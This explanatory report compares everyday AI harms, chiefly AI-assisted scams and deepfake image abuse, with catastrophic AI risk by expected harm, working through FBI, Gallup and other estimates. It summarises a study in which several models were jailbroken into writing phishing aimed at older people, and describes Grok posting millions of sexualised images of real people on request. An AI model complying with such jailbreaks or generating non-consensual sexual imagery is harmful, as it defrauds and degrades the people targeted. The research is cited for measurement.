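# Everyday AI Harms and Catastrophic AI Risk Compared by Expected Harm

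## What is being compared

People use AI systems to run scams, harass others and make sexual images of people without their consent, and organisations use AI systems that treat some groups worse than others. These harms happen every day and mostly fall on one person at a time. Researchers, governments and AI companies also worry about rarer events that could kill or ruin very large numbers of people at once, such as a pandemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. The question is whether a year's worth of everyday harms could be as large as the loss from such events, weighted by their probability.

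The answer matters to whoever decides what AI companies test for. Testing effort is limited, and most companies that publish rules for testing their strongest models direct it at catastrophes. If everyday harm is of the same order, size alone cannot justify that division. Testing for fraud or image abuse would need a justification other than size if catastrophes outweigh everyday harm by a wide margin.

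### Everyday harm and catastrophe

Everyday harm is AI-related harm that happens often and is small, in each instance, compared with a catastrophe. For example, a man might upload a photograph of a colleague to a "nudify" app and pass the fake nude picture round the office. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded AI incidents, classes such apps as "harm by design" because the developer built them for this use. The colleague may suffer for years, but the harm still counts as everyday because such harm affects one person at a time and happens often.

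Scams, harassment and intimate-image abuse usually involve someone who means harm. Hoffmann's examples of misuse include 4chan users who used a commercial voice-synthesis model in 2023 to make hateful and violent impersonations of celebrities. Discrimination is often unintended, and Hoffmann classifies bias as an AI failure, under unintentional harm. Discrimination therefore needs a different remedy, because security measures that stop malicious users do not stop a hiring system from marking down applicants from one group.

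A catastrophe is a rare event with very large losses. The standard example is a pandemic that someone without expert training starts on purpose, using a pathogen that a model helped them make. Magic, which builds coding models, names this threat in its safety policy. That policy is one of twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that studies how developers evaluate their models for severe risks.

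Writers define "catastrophic" differently, so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little without its definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population (which works out to some 800 million people) and still allows recovery. Existential risk is their more severe category, for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. A disaster that affected fifty million people would not count as catastrophic under their definition.

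*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) catalogues both everyday and catastrophic harms. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by cause and by domain. Fraud, scams and humiliating sexual imagery are in the subdomain next to cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, while discrimination is in a separate domain with toxic content. The repository does not rank the risks by size, which this comparison requires.

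The comparison also assumes that everyday harms and catastrophic risk are separate, which Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the "accumulative" hypothesis she sets out, smaller disruptions build up and weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. If she is right, part of the harm from a catastrophe should be counted as everyday harm, and a comparison that treats the two as unrelated understates everyday harm.

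### What developers test for

A frontier capability assessment is a test, usually before release, of whether one of the most capable AI models has abilities that could enable serious harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common methods. Testers can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that they already judged safe. They can look for a "bottleneck" skill that experts believe an attack depends on, such as the ability to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Or they can simulate the attack by having beginners carry out a core sequence of its steps with and without the model, then measure how much the model helps. Simulations with human participants need specialists and take longer than benchmarks, so limits on effort constrain them more.

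A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies revise these frameworks often. METR's index *Published company policies* lists four new versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026, so any statement about what a framework covers needs a date.

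The thresholds mostly describe abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer with such a limit would have to write down how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which is half of the comparison with everyday harm. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer left out everyday harms because it judged them smaller or for some other reason.

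Everyday harm may also come from systems that frontier assessments don't cover. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to model capability, since many incidents involve single-purpose systems. Her source is a database of press reports, which favour striking cases, so the finding is better evidence of the variety of ways harm occurs than of how often each occurs.

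### Risk and expected harm

The comparison uses "risk" to mean probability multiplied by consequence, one of four technical senses Kasirzadeh lists. For example, if a chatbot gives incorrect medical advice in 1 percent of consultations and the average liability claim costs 500,000 dollars, the risk is 5,000 dollars per consultation. The word can also mean an unwanted event that may happen ("power-seeking AI is a major risk"), the cause of such an event ("insufficient testing is a risk"), or the event's probability, as in a 5 percent risk that a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

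Everyday harm and catastrophe can be put on one scale when risk is defined as probability times consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this definition entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear power, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Some risk analysts accept no other definition. Several philosophers object that it leaves out things a risk assessment should include.

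Official standards define risk more loosely than the formula does. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", as reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page, and the effect may be good or bad. Organisations that follow the standard commonly rank their risks by likelihood and impact, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consequence–likelihood matrix, a grid of the two, among the usual tools. But the objectives are those of an organisation, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out, so a company could apply the standard faithfully and give very little weight to a stranger's loss to a scammer. The EU's AI Act suits the comparison better because it defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and aims to protect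 people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The word "combination" does not specify a formula. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the most straightforward reading "expected risk", which multiplies the severity of each possible event by its probability and adds up the products. If there is a 30 percent chance of a harm of size 1,000 and a 70 percent chance of no harm, the expected risk is 300. Expected harm is another name for the same quantity.

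A certain loss and an unlikely disaster can have the same expected harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in one year a million people each lose 1,000 dollars to AI-assisted scams. The total loss is 1 billion dollars, and it is certain. Suppose also that in the same year there is a 1 percent chance of an AI-enabled disaster that would destroy 100 billion dollars. The disaster's expected harm is 1 percent of 100 billion, which is also 1 billion dollars. A government that cared only about expected harm would pay as much to prevent one as the other. But there is a 99 percent chance that the scam victims lose 1 billion dollars and the disaster does not happen.

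The two harms tie only if the disaster's probability is 1 percent. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who takes probability from observed counts, may assign zero to an event that has never happened, while a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and arrives at a figure above zero. At zero, the disaster adds nothing to expected harm, and at 10 percent it outweighs the scams ten to one (arithmetic). There are no past cases to settle the choice. Every version of the comparison sets a toll that investigators can count against a probability that someone must estimate.

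### Putting deaths and dollars together

Comparing the money lost to scams with the lives lost in pandemics requires a common unit. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay 142 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives this same value, 14.2 million dollars, for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012.

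At that rate, the 100-billion-dollar disaster is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths and the year of scams to about 70. The conversion is convenient but somewhat strained, because it prices small changes in risk across a large population, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person. Many everyday harms are also hard to price. Gasiola and colleagues recount that the European Commission concluded it could not quantify the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes put a figure on such harm. One ordered the Commission itself to pay 400 euros to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad, though that sum may not measure what the person lost.

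### Three ways to weight the same losses

Most people would hesitate to call a million losses of 1,000 dollars as bad as seventy deaths, even if both have the same total dollar value. Expected harm counts every dollar equally, regardless of who loses it or how. Three common weightings count some losses more than others, and each can rank one of these harms above the other.

Severity weighting counts a harm for more the worse it is for the person who suffers it. A crude version squares each person's loss, and *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) describes a formula of this type for medical AI. With squaring, the scams' million losses of 1,000 dollars each score 1 trillion points. The disaster's score depends on how its damage is spread. If 100,000 people lose a million dollars each, the expected score is 1,000 trillion, a thousand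 times that of the scams. If a billion people lose 100 dollars each, it is 0.1 trillion, a tenth of the scams' score. The total damage is 100 billion dollars in both cases, so severity weighting gives more weight to whichever side causes larger losses per person, not to catastrophes as such.

Regulators can also give severity priority without a formula. Gasiola and colleagues note that expected risk can rate an extreme harm as minimal if its probability is low enough. A "severity-first" regulator avoids this by discarding every harm below some level of severity and estimating probabilities only for the rest. Frontier safety frameworks work in much the same way. Developers decide in advance which outcomes are severe enough to matter, and they exclude the others before calculating any expected harm. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as severity-first too, yet it bans most emotion recognition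 in the workplace, which threatens no mass casualties, because it intrudes on each worker's rights. Which harms a severity-first approach keeps therefore depends on whether "severe" means severe for one person or severe in total.

Event-size weighting uses the total loss from each event, and counts losses for more when they occur in one large event than when they are spread over many small ones. The reasoning is that a single large event can overwhelm hospitals, insurers or governments that would have coped with the same losses one at a time. If every dollar counts double in any event that costs more than a billion, the scams stay at 1 billion and the disaster rises to 2 billion. This weighting can only raise the catastrophe's total relative to that of the everyday harms. The obvious objection is that a scam victim loses just as much when other victims lose their money on different days.

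The choice of event matters even before any weights are applied. Suppose the million scam losses, at $1,000 each, came from a billion interactions with AI systems. Each interaction then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss and an expected harm of one dollar, which seems negligible, but the total over the year is a billion dollars. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies may engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation gives them the lower risk class.

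Irreversibility weighting gives more weight to harms that nobody can repair or undo. For example, it might count each dollar of permanent loss triple. If the scam victims never recover their money, but rebuilding repairs 90 billion of the disaster's 100 billion dollars in damage, the scams score 3 billion and the disaster 1.2 billion. If half the victims get their money back and the disaster's damage is permanent, the scams score 2 billion and the disaster 3 billion.

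The argument for this weighting is strongest for the most severe harms. Grey and Segerie observe that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe to build better safeguards, and that some researchers therefore give priority to preventing such catastrophes, even unlikely ones, alongside work on current harms. They add that people disagree about the balance. Their argument applies to losses that allow no recovery, which need not include a disaster that costs 100 billion dollars or even one that affects a tenth of humanity.

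## Losses from scams and the share due to AI

Scams are the easiest everyday harm to measure because the losses are in money. Even so, the main estimates for 2025 range from $21 billion to $442 billion. Part of the gap arises because the smallest figure covers complaints to one American agency, while the largest covers 42 countries. The rest comes from differences in method. The share of losses due to AI is harder to estimate, because the available figures count scams in which the victim noticed AI, some of which would have succeeded without it.

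### Estimates of the total

The smallest figure counts only the losses that victims report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this, and the rest includes crimes such as ransomware and data breaches. Investment scams cost the most, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money, so the IC3 total includes losses to firms as well as individuals.

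Surveys also reach victims who never complain to the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) asked 5,173 US adults whether a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. About 6 percent said yes, or about 15.1 million people, with an average loss of 4,371 dollars. Multiplying the share of victims by the adult population and the average loss gives about 68 billion dollars. Respondents described only their household's most costly scam, so the figure leaves out losses from any others.

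Gallup's 95 percent interval for the total is wide, from 33 to 114 billion dollars, because a few people lose far more than the rest. Across all the scams respondents described, including those that hit someone else in the household, the median loss was 500 dollars and the mean was 5,578. Gallup extrapolates from a few hundred victims to 15 million, so a handful of very large losses can change the mean substantially.

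The 442 billion comes from the *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025) by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit that brings together companies and public bodies. The Alliance surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets, of whom 23 percent had lost money to scammers in the previous twelve months. It interviewed its American respondents in February and March 2025, so their losses fell mostly in 2024, although press accounts give 442 billion as the figure for 2025. The 422 billion in the headline of PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026) is a mistake, since the article's text and the Alliance's report both have 442 billion.

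The American part of that estimate is 64.8 billion dollars, close to Gallup's 68 billion. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the Alliance found that 22 percent of US adults had lost money, at an average of 1,087 dollars each, while Gallup found about a quarter as many victims, who had lost four times as much each. Two differences in method widen this gap. The Alliance counts identity theft, which Gallup leaves out unless someone tricked the victim, and it discards at least the top 2 percent of reported losses as outliers. Discarding those losses lowers its average, and if some of them were real, its total is too low.

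The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's newer survey, *Global State of Scams* (2026), casts further doubt on the 442 billion figure, because only 9 percent of the 58,900 adults surveyed in 42 markets had lost money. If the average loss had stayed the same, the total would fall to about 173 billion (arithmetic), though the average may also have changed. Scams probably did not fall by more than half in a year, and a change in the questions or the sample is a more likely explanation. The Alliance also gives inconsistent figures for the share of adults who encountered a scam, with 75 percent on its web page and 64 percent in its press release, *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026).

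### The multiplier of seven

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, scales up the losses in FBI complaints to account for victims who do not report. It relies on a 2017 federal survey in which about 14 percent of fraud victims reported to law enforcement. Dividing 1 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 7.1, which raises the FBI's total from $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion.

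The Federation multiplies every FBI figure by 7.1. This gives its totals for investment scams, for victims under 20 and for California, as well as its 6.3 billion dollars for AI-enabled crime, for which the FBI reports 893 million. In its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Federation writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The 148.2 billion total already includes that money, because the FBI also counts complaints labeled "AI related" under other headings.

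A single multiplier is probably too crude, because the 14 percent is a share of victims and people who lose more are more likely to report. Gallup found that 3 percent of scams under 125 dollars were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, against 20 percent of scams of 2,000 dollars or more. Reports therefore cover a larger share of the money than of the victims, so a multiplier based on victims overstates the loss. Gallup's estimate of 68 billion dollars is only 3.8 times the FBI's fraud total, and even the top of Gallup's interval is 6.4 times that total (arithmetic).

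The multiplier could also be too low, because the 14 percent covers reports to any law enforcement body, and fewer victims go to the FBI than to the police in general. In Gallup's survey, 7 percent of scams reached federal law enforcement. In another US survey, described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 15 percent of victims told federal law enforcement and 28 percent told state or local police. The Federation calls its choice conservative because some studies put reporting at 4 to 5 percent, which implies a multiplier of 20 to 25. But 25 times the FBI's figure is 522 billion dollars, which would mean that Americans alone lost more than the Alliance's estimate for 42 countries. The Federation also applies the multiplier to losses from ransomware and business email compromise, although a survey of individual fraud victims is poor evidence of how often companies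 report.

Gallup's figure is the better guide to what individual Americans lose because it comes from surveying them and has a stated margin of error. The best available global estimate is the Alliance's $442 billion, but it has no published margin of error, and the 2026 survey casts doubt on it.

| Estimate | Method | Total loss | AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints filed in 2025 | $20.877 billion | $893 million, 4.3% of losses |
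| Gallup | Survey of 5,173 US adults | $68 billion ($33–114 billion) | 12% of scams |
| Consumer Federation of America | FBI figures times 7.1 | $148.2 billion | $6.3 billion, 4.3% of losses |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets | $442 billion | $19–53 billion (arithmetic, explained below) |

### How often victims notice AI

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses (calculated from the totals). Some victims heard a cloned voice that sounded like a relative in trouble. Others joined an investment club after seeing a fake video of a celebrity or chief executive endorsing it.

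In the FBI's data, the average loss in a complaint that mentions AI is about 39,900 dollars, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because investment scams, the costliest large category, make up 19 percent of the AI complaints but only 7 percent of all complaints. Outside investment scams, the average loss is about 14,500 dollars for AI complaints and 13,100 for all complaints (arithmetic). The data therefore give little reason to think that AI makes a scam of a given type much more expensive for its victim.

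Gallup's 12 percent is a share of scams, not of the money lost. It comes from 472 people who described a scam that had cost them or someone in their household money in 2025, and who judged for themselves whether it included AI or a deepfake. Twelve percent of 472 is fewer than 60 people. Gallup's margin of error for this group is 5.2 percentage points, which would put the true share between about 7 and 17 percent.

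Gallup's AI share is five times the FBI's by number of cases. One likely reason is that Gallup asked every victim about AI, while people who file complaints are mainly concerned with getting their money back and may not mention it. Differences between crime types in the FBI data fit this explanation. AI complaints account for 7 percent of investment losses, where victims may see a fake video, but only 1 percent of losses from business email compromise, where all they see is a well-written email (arithmetic). Another possible explanation for this pattern is that criminals use AI less in email fraud.

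The FBI believes that many victims do not notice when a scam uses AI. It cites the gap between the $632 million in losses from investment scams reported as involving AI and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. This is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. The Federation's AI figure does not help settle the question, because the Federation multiplies both the AI losses and the total by 7.1, which leaves the AI share at the FBI's 4.3 percent.

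### From AI involvement to AI-attributable loss

The share of scam losses due to AI is the part that would not have happened without AI. Estimating it from victims' reports requires two corrections, one that raises the reported share and one that lowers it.

Some victims don't notice that a scammer used AI, so the reported share of losses involving AI is too low. If victims recognise AI in half of the scams that use it, a reported share of 4.3 percent implies a true share of 8.6 percent. But some of those losses would have happened without AI. For example, a scammer who used a chatbot to fix the grammar of an email might have succeeded without it. If that is true of half the AI-assisted losses, the share due to AI is 4.3 percent, the same as the reported share.

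The two corrections cancel in this example only because both fractions are one half. If victims recognise the use of AI in a quarter of AI scams and 80 percent of the losses from those scams depend on AI, the share of losses attributable to AI works out to 13.8 percent. If victims recognise it in nearly all AI scams and 20 percent of the losses depend on AI, the share is about 0.9 percent. Nobody has measured either fraction across scams in general.

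Experiments on phishing give some evidence about the second fraction. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or handing over information, and many scams begin with one. Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12 percent clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for emails that human experts wrote for each recipient, 54 percent for emails from an AI tool that researched each person and wrote the message by itself, and 56 percent for AI emails that a human had checked and improved.

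The share of losses due to AI depends on what scammers would have done without it. If they would have sent the ordinary emails, AI raised their success rate 4.5 times, so 78 percent of the successes depended on it. If they would have hired an expert to write to the same people, AI added nothing to the success rate. Few scammers could afford an expert for every target, and AI probably helps them mainly by making personal messages cheap enough to send to everyone. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

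The study averaged only about 25 people per group, so a rate of 54 percent could be off by nearly 20 points. It also measured clicks rather than losses, and many people who click on a link stop before they send money. Long investment scams depend on weeks of conversation, which the experiment did not test. But the models date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested whether six leading models would help write phishing messages when a user tried to get around their safeguards. With some methods, several models complied almost every time. Heiding and Lermen then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and the emails succeeded with 11 percent of them. That rate covers only AI-written emails, so it can't be compared with how often human-written emails would have deceived the same people. Phishing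 that works on older people matters for the size of losses because older victims lose more. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the FBI's AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, which works out to about $112,000 each.

In 2026, UA.News' *Asia fraud losses estimated at $136.5 billion in a year* reported a stronger claim from the Alliance's managing director, Jorij Abraham. He cited research that found AI-written phishing messages about five times as effective as those scammers write themselves. The article does not identify the research, but the ratio is close to the 54 to 12 percent found in the 2024 experiment, so his claim may rest on that result.

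### A range of 19 to 53 billion dollars

Applying the American AI shares to the worldwide total of 442 billion dollars gives a rough estimate of AI-linked scam losses in a year. The FBI's 4.3 percent gives 19 billion dollars, and Gallup's 12 percent gives 53 billion. This range depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the American shares hold worldwide. The Alliance's figures imply that 85 percent of the 442 billion was lost outside the United States. Scammers elsewhere may use AI less, because labour is cheap or because models work less well in the local language. They may just as well use it more, because AI translation lets them reach victims whose language they do not speak.

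The upper figure also assumes that AI scams cost as much as the average scam, because Gallup's 12 percent is a share of scams, not of money lost. If AI scams cost 1.9 times the average, as in the FBI's AI complaints, they would account for 23 percent of the money lost, and the upper figure would be 102 billion dollars. That adjustment would be too large if Gallup's respondents had noticed AI mostly in small shopping scams.

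The total is also uncertain. Using the 173 billion dollars implied by the Alliance's 2026 survey lowers the range to 7 to 21 billion dollars (arithmetic). The range also assumes that losses from scams in which victims noticed AI equal losses from scams that AI caused, which is true only if the two corrections above cancel.

A figure below 10 billion dollars or around 100 billion is therefore hard to rule out. The range of 19 to 53 billion is still a useful central estimate because it uses published shares and anyone can change an assumption and redo the calculation. For the United States alone, applying the same shares to Gallup's total of 68 billion dollars gives 2.9 to 8.2 billion dollars a year. This estimate is firmer because the total and the shares come from the same country.

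### Stolen money and social loss

Economists distinguish a transfer from a social loss. A scammer who takes 1,000 dollars from a pensioner gains what the pensioner loses, whereas a flood that destroys 1,000 dollars' worth of furniture makes someone poorer and nobody richer. On this view, society's loss from a scam consists of the effort scammers put into stealing, the cost of guarding against them, and the victims' distress and lost time, and excludes the stolen money itself. If half the stolen money counted as a transfer, a loss of 19 to 53 billion dollars would fall to about 10 to 27 billion (arithmetic).

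There are good reasons to subtract little of the thief's gain from the victim's loss. Counting that gain as a benefit treats the thief as having the same claim on the money as its owner, and many people would reject that. The money can also pay for further harm. The FBI reports that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of the large cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. And when theft pays well, more people take it up instead of doing other work they might have done. AI may reduce this lost work for each dollar stolen, because a scam that runs largely on software takes less labour. The victims would lose as much as before, but a larger part of the loss would be a pure transfer.

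The rule for counting transfers affects the comparison with catastrophes. Subtracting them lowers the estimated harm from scams but barely changes the estimate for a pandemic, which mostly destroys lives and output and transfers little wealth.

Refunds have a limited effect on total losses. Gallup and the Alliance both asked for the amount originally lost, including any money the victim later got back. In two-thirds of the scams reported to Gallup, the victim recovered nothing. Only money taken back from the scammer reduces the total, because a bank that refunds a customer out of its own funds takes on the loss itself.

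AI also prevents some losses. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The 2024 phishing experiment also tested whether models could detect suspicious emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught well over 90 percent of the phishing emails with few false alarms. A person who pastes a suspicious text message into a chatbot before replying could avoid a loss.

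OpenAI's ratio can't be subtracted from the range, though, because it counts uses and not dollars. One scammer's session might produce messages for thousands of people, while one check protects one person, who often already suspected a scam. The ratio is also the company's own estimate about its own product, and it can include only the scammers OpenAI recognised. A bigger problem is that loss statistics leave out prevented scams. The 442 billion already reflects whatever AI prevented, while the 19 to 53 billion estimates the harm from AI without subtracting the losses it prevented. The net effect of AI on scam losses must be smaller than that range, and nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller.

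### Costs beyond the money

Scams often harm more than a household's finances. In Gallup's survey, 73 percent of people in households that a scammer had hit reported that it harmed their mental health or wellbeing, and 28 percent called the effect very negative. Among respondents who lived with the victim, 65 percent reported a negative effect on themselves. The survey also found that 21 percent of respondents described a severe financial hardship for the household and another 25 percent a moderate one. Even among those who got all the money back, 38 percent reported at least a moderate hardship. One woman in her sixties spent the rest of the month worrying whether her refund would arrive.

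The same loss hurts poorer households more. Among households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58 percent called the hardship severe or moderate. Worldwide, the Alliance found in 2026 that 16 percent of people who had lost money could not pay for essentials such as rent or groceries. Since 9 percent of adults had lost money, this works out to about 1.4 percent of adults in the markets surveyed.

No one has estimated these effects in dollars, but they are not small compared with the financial losses. If 12 percent of Gallup's 15.1 million victims noticed AI, about 1.8 million American adults lose money each year to a scam in which they noticed it. If they react as other victims do, about 1.3 million of them suffer some harm to their mental health (our calculation). How much weight this harm gets for irreversibility depends on how long it lasts.

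Dollar losses leave out most of the harm from some crimes, such as extortion, which frightens people whether or not they pay. The FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, and the victims had paid a total of only $2.9 million, an average of about $1,700 per complaint (our calculation).

Scams also harm people who never fall for them. Four in ten American adults receive a scam attempt at least once a day, and many become wary of legitimate offers. One of Gallup's interviewees, after losing money to a fake advertisement, was afraid to buy her daughter's birthday present from a real shop. In the Alliance's 2025 survey, 14 percent of people who had experienced a scam had cut back on their normal spending. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate leaves out these effects, as well as the legal and administrative costs of dealing with scams.

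### The trend

Annual losses reported to the FBI rose from 4.2 billion dollars in 2020 to 6.9 billion in 2021, 10.3 billion in 2022, 12.5 billion in 2023, 16.6 billion in 2024 and 20.9 billion in 2025. The timing does not fit well with AI as the cause. Losses grew by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, before chatbots were widely available, and by between 21 and 33 percent in each year since. Some of the increase may also reflect more people reporting. AI could still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, and the totals alone cannot rule that out.

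Other series are no clearer. The Alliance's estimate fell from more than $1 trillion in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) to $442 billion a year later, but only because the Alliance stopped extrapolating from the surveyed countries to the whole world and removed more of the extreme answers. Australia's figures suggest that losses need not keep rising. ScamInfo.ai's *Scammers Are Changing Their Tactics* (2026), a company press release that compiles official figures, puts Australian losses at 2.18 billion Australian dollars in 2025, nearly 30 percent below their 2022 peak but up 7.8 percent from 2024. The company attributes the lower level to action by banks, telecoms firms and platforms.

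There is more direct evidence that scammers are adopting AI tools. ZeroFox, a security company, found that the number of phishing pages on the free tiers of nine developer platforms and AI app builders more than quadrupled in two years, to 10,600, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by PYMNTS. The count doesn't measure victims, and some of these pages may have replaced ones scammers would have built by hand. The FBI counted AI complaints separately for the first time in 2025, so its next annual report will allow the first year-on-year comparison of losses in which victims mentioned AI.

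## Image abuse, harassment and discrimination

Unlike scam victims, people who suffer image abuse, harassment or discrimination mostly lose things other than money, such as privacy, sleep, a job or medical care. Researchers therefore count images, reports or people, and these counts can't be converted into one another. Three million images might show three million women or a hundred thousand. Comparing these harms with catastrophes requires knowing how many people are harmed and having some idea of what each suffers.

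### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's post asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days.

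The best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 8. Using an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65 percent of the sample. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised.

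The sample is large enough that sampling error barely affects the estimate of 3 million. It has a larger effect on the Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 (arithmetic).

The definition is a bigger source of doubt. The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, in a sexual pose, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the requests that produced the images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The 3 million therefore includes images of invented people, and perhaps of users who asked for a picture of themselves, as well as photographs of women that strangers had altered.

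Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected its own 20,000 images between December 25 and January 1, and reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. Given all three counts, there is little doubt that Grok made millions of sexualised images.

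Nobody has counted the people in the 1.8 million images. Conger and colleagues cite a finding that Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that ratio, the images would show roughly 160,000 women. The true number could be several times higher, because such forums concentrate on celebrities, while only 6 percent of the images AI Forensics collected showed public figures.

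The evidence that most targets had not agreed is stronger. AI Forensics found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that 83 percent of those who requested images appeared to be men.

These eleven days are a poor basis for a yearly rate because X limited image generation to paying users on about January 8 and later barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent. But these counts cover only Grok's public account on X. AI Forensics reports that Grok's separate app and website made far more explicit material, and nobody has published an estimate of how much.

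### Surveys of victims

Surveys are more useful here because they count people. The largest survey on AI images of children is part of Disrupting Harm, a project by UNICEF, the police organisation INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. Interviewers asked roughly 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country how often in the past year someone had used AI "to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Every answer except "never" counted as a yes.

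UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimated that deepfake abuse had at least 1.2 million victims across 11 countries in one year. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, gives 1.1 million for nine of those countries, with rates ranging from 0.4 percent in Montenegro to 4.3 percent in North Macedonia and averaging 2 percent.

These totals are based on few answers. Brazil's estimate of 500,000 children, or 3 percent, comes from about 30 children in the sample. If the survey is treated as a simple random sample, chance alone would allow a figure between roughly 325,000 and 680,000. The researchers warn that the figures may be too low because children may not know that such images of them exist. Some children may also have blamed AI for an image that someone made with ordinary editing software.

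*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry, Beard and colleagues, 2024), the widest survey of adults, covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2 percent reported being victims of fake sexual imagery and 1.8 percent admitted some part in such abuse. The victimization rate resembles the one for children, but the countries and questions differ. The survey predates the Grok episode, so it probably understates the problem today.

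In the same nine countries, about 800,000 children told the children's survey that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission (arithmetic from the country figures). That is fewer than the roughly 1.1 million affected by AI images, though the survey does not make this comparison itself and some children belong to both groups. The harms also differ in seriousness, because a fake may never have left its maker's phone, while other people saw the shared images.

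The AI-attributable share is much easier to judge for these images than for scams. Few people could make a convincing fake nude of a classmate before AI tools existed, so nearly all such images depend on AI. The exceptions are crude fakes that someone could have made by hand. One young woman from Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she opened a message at school and found her head on another woman's body.

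### Reports to hotlines

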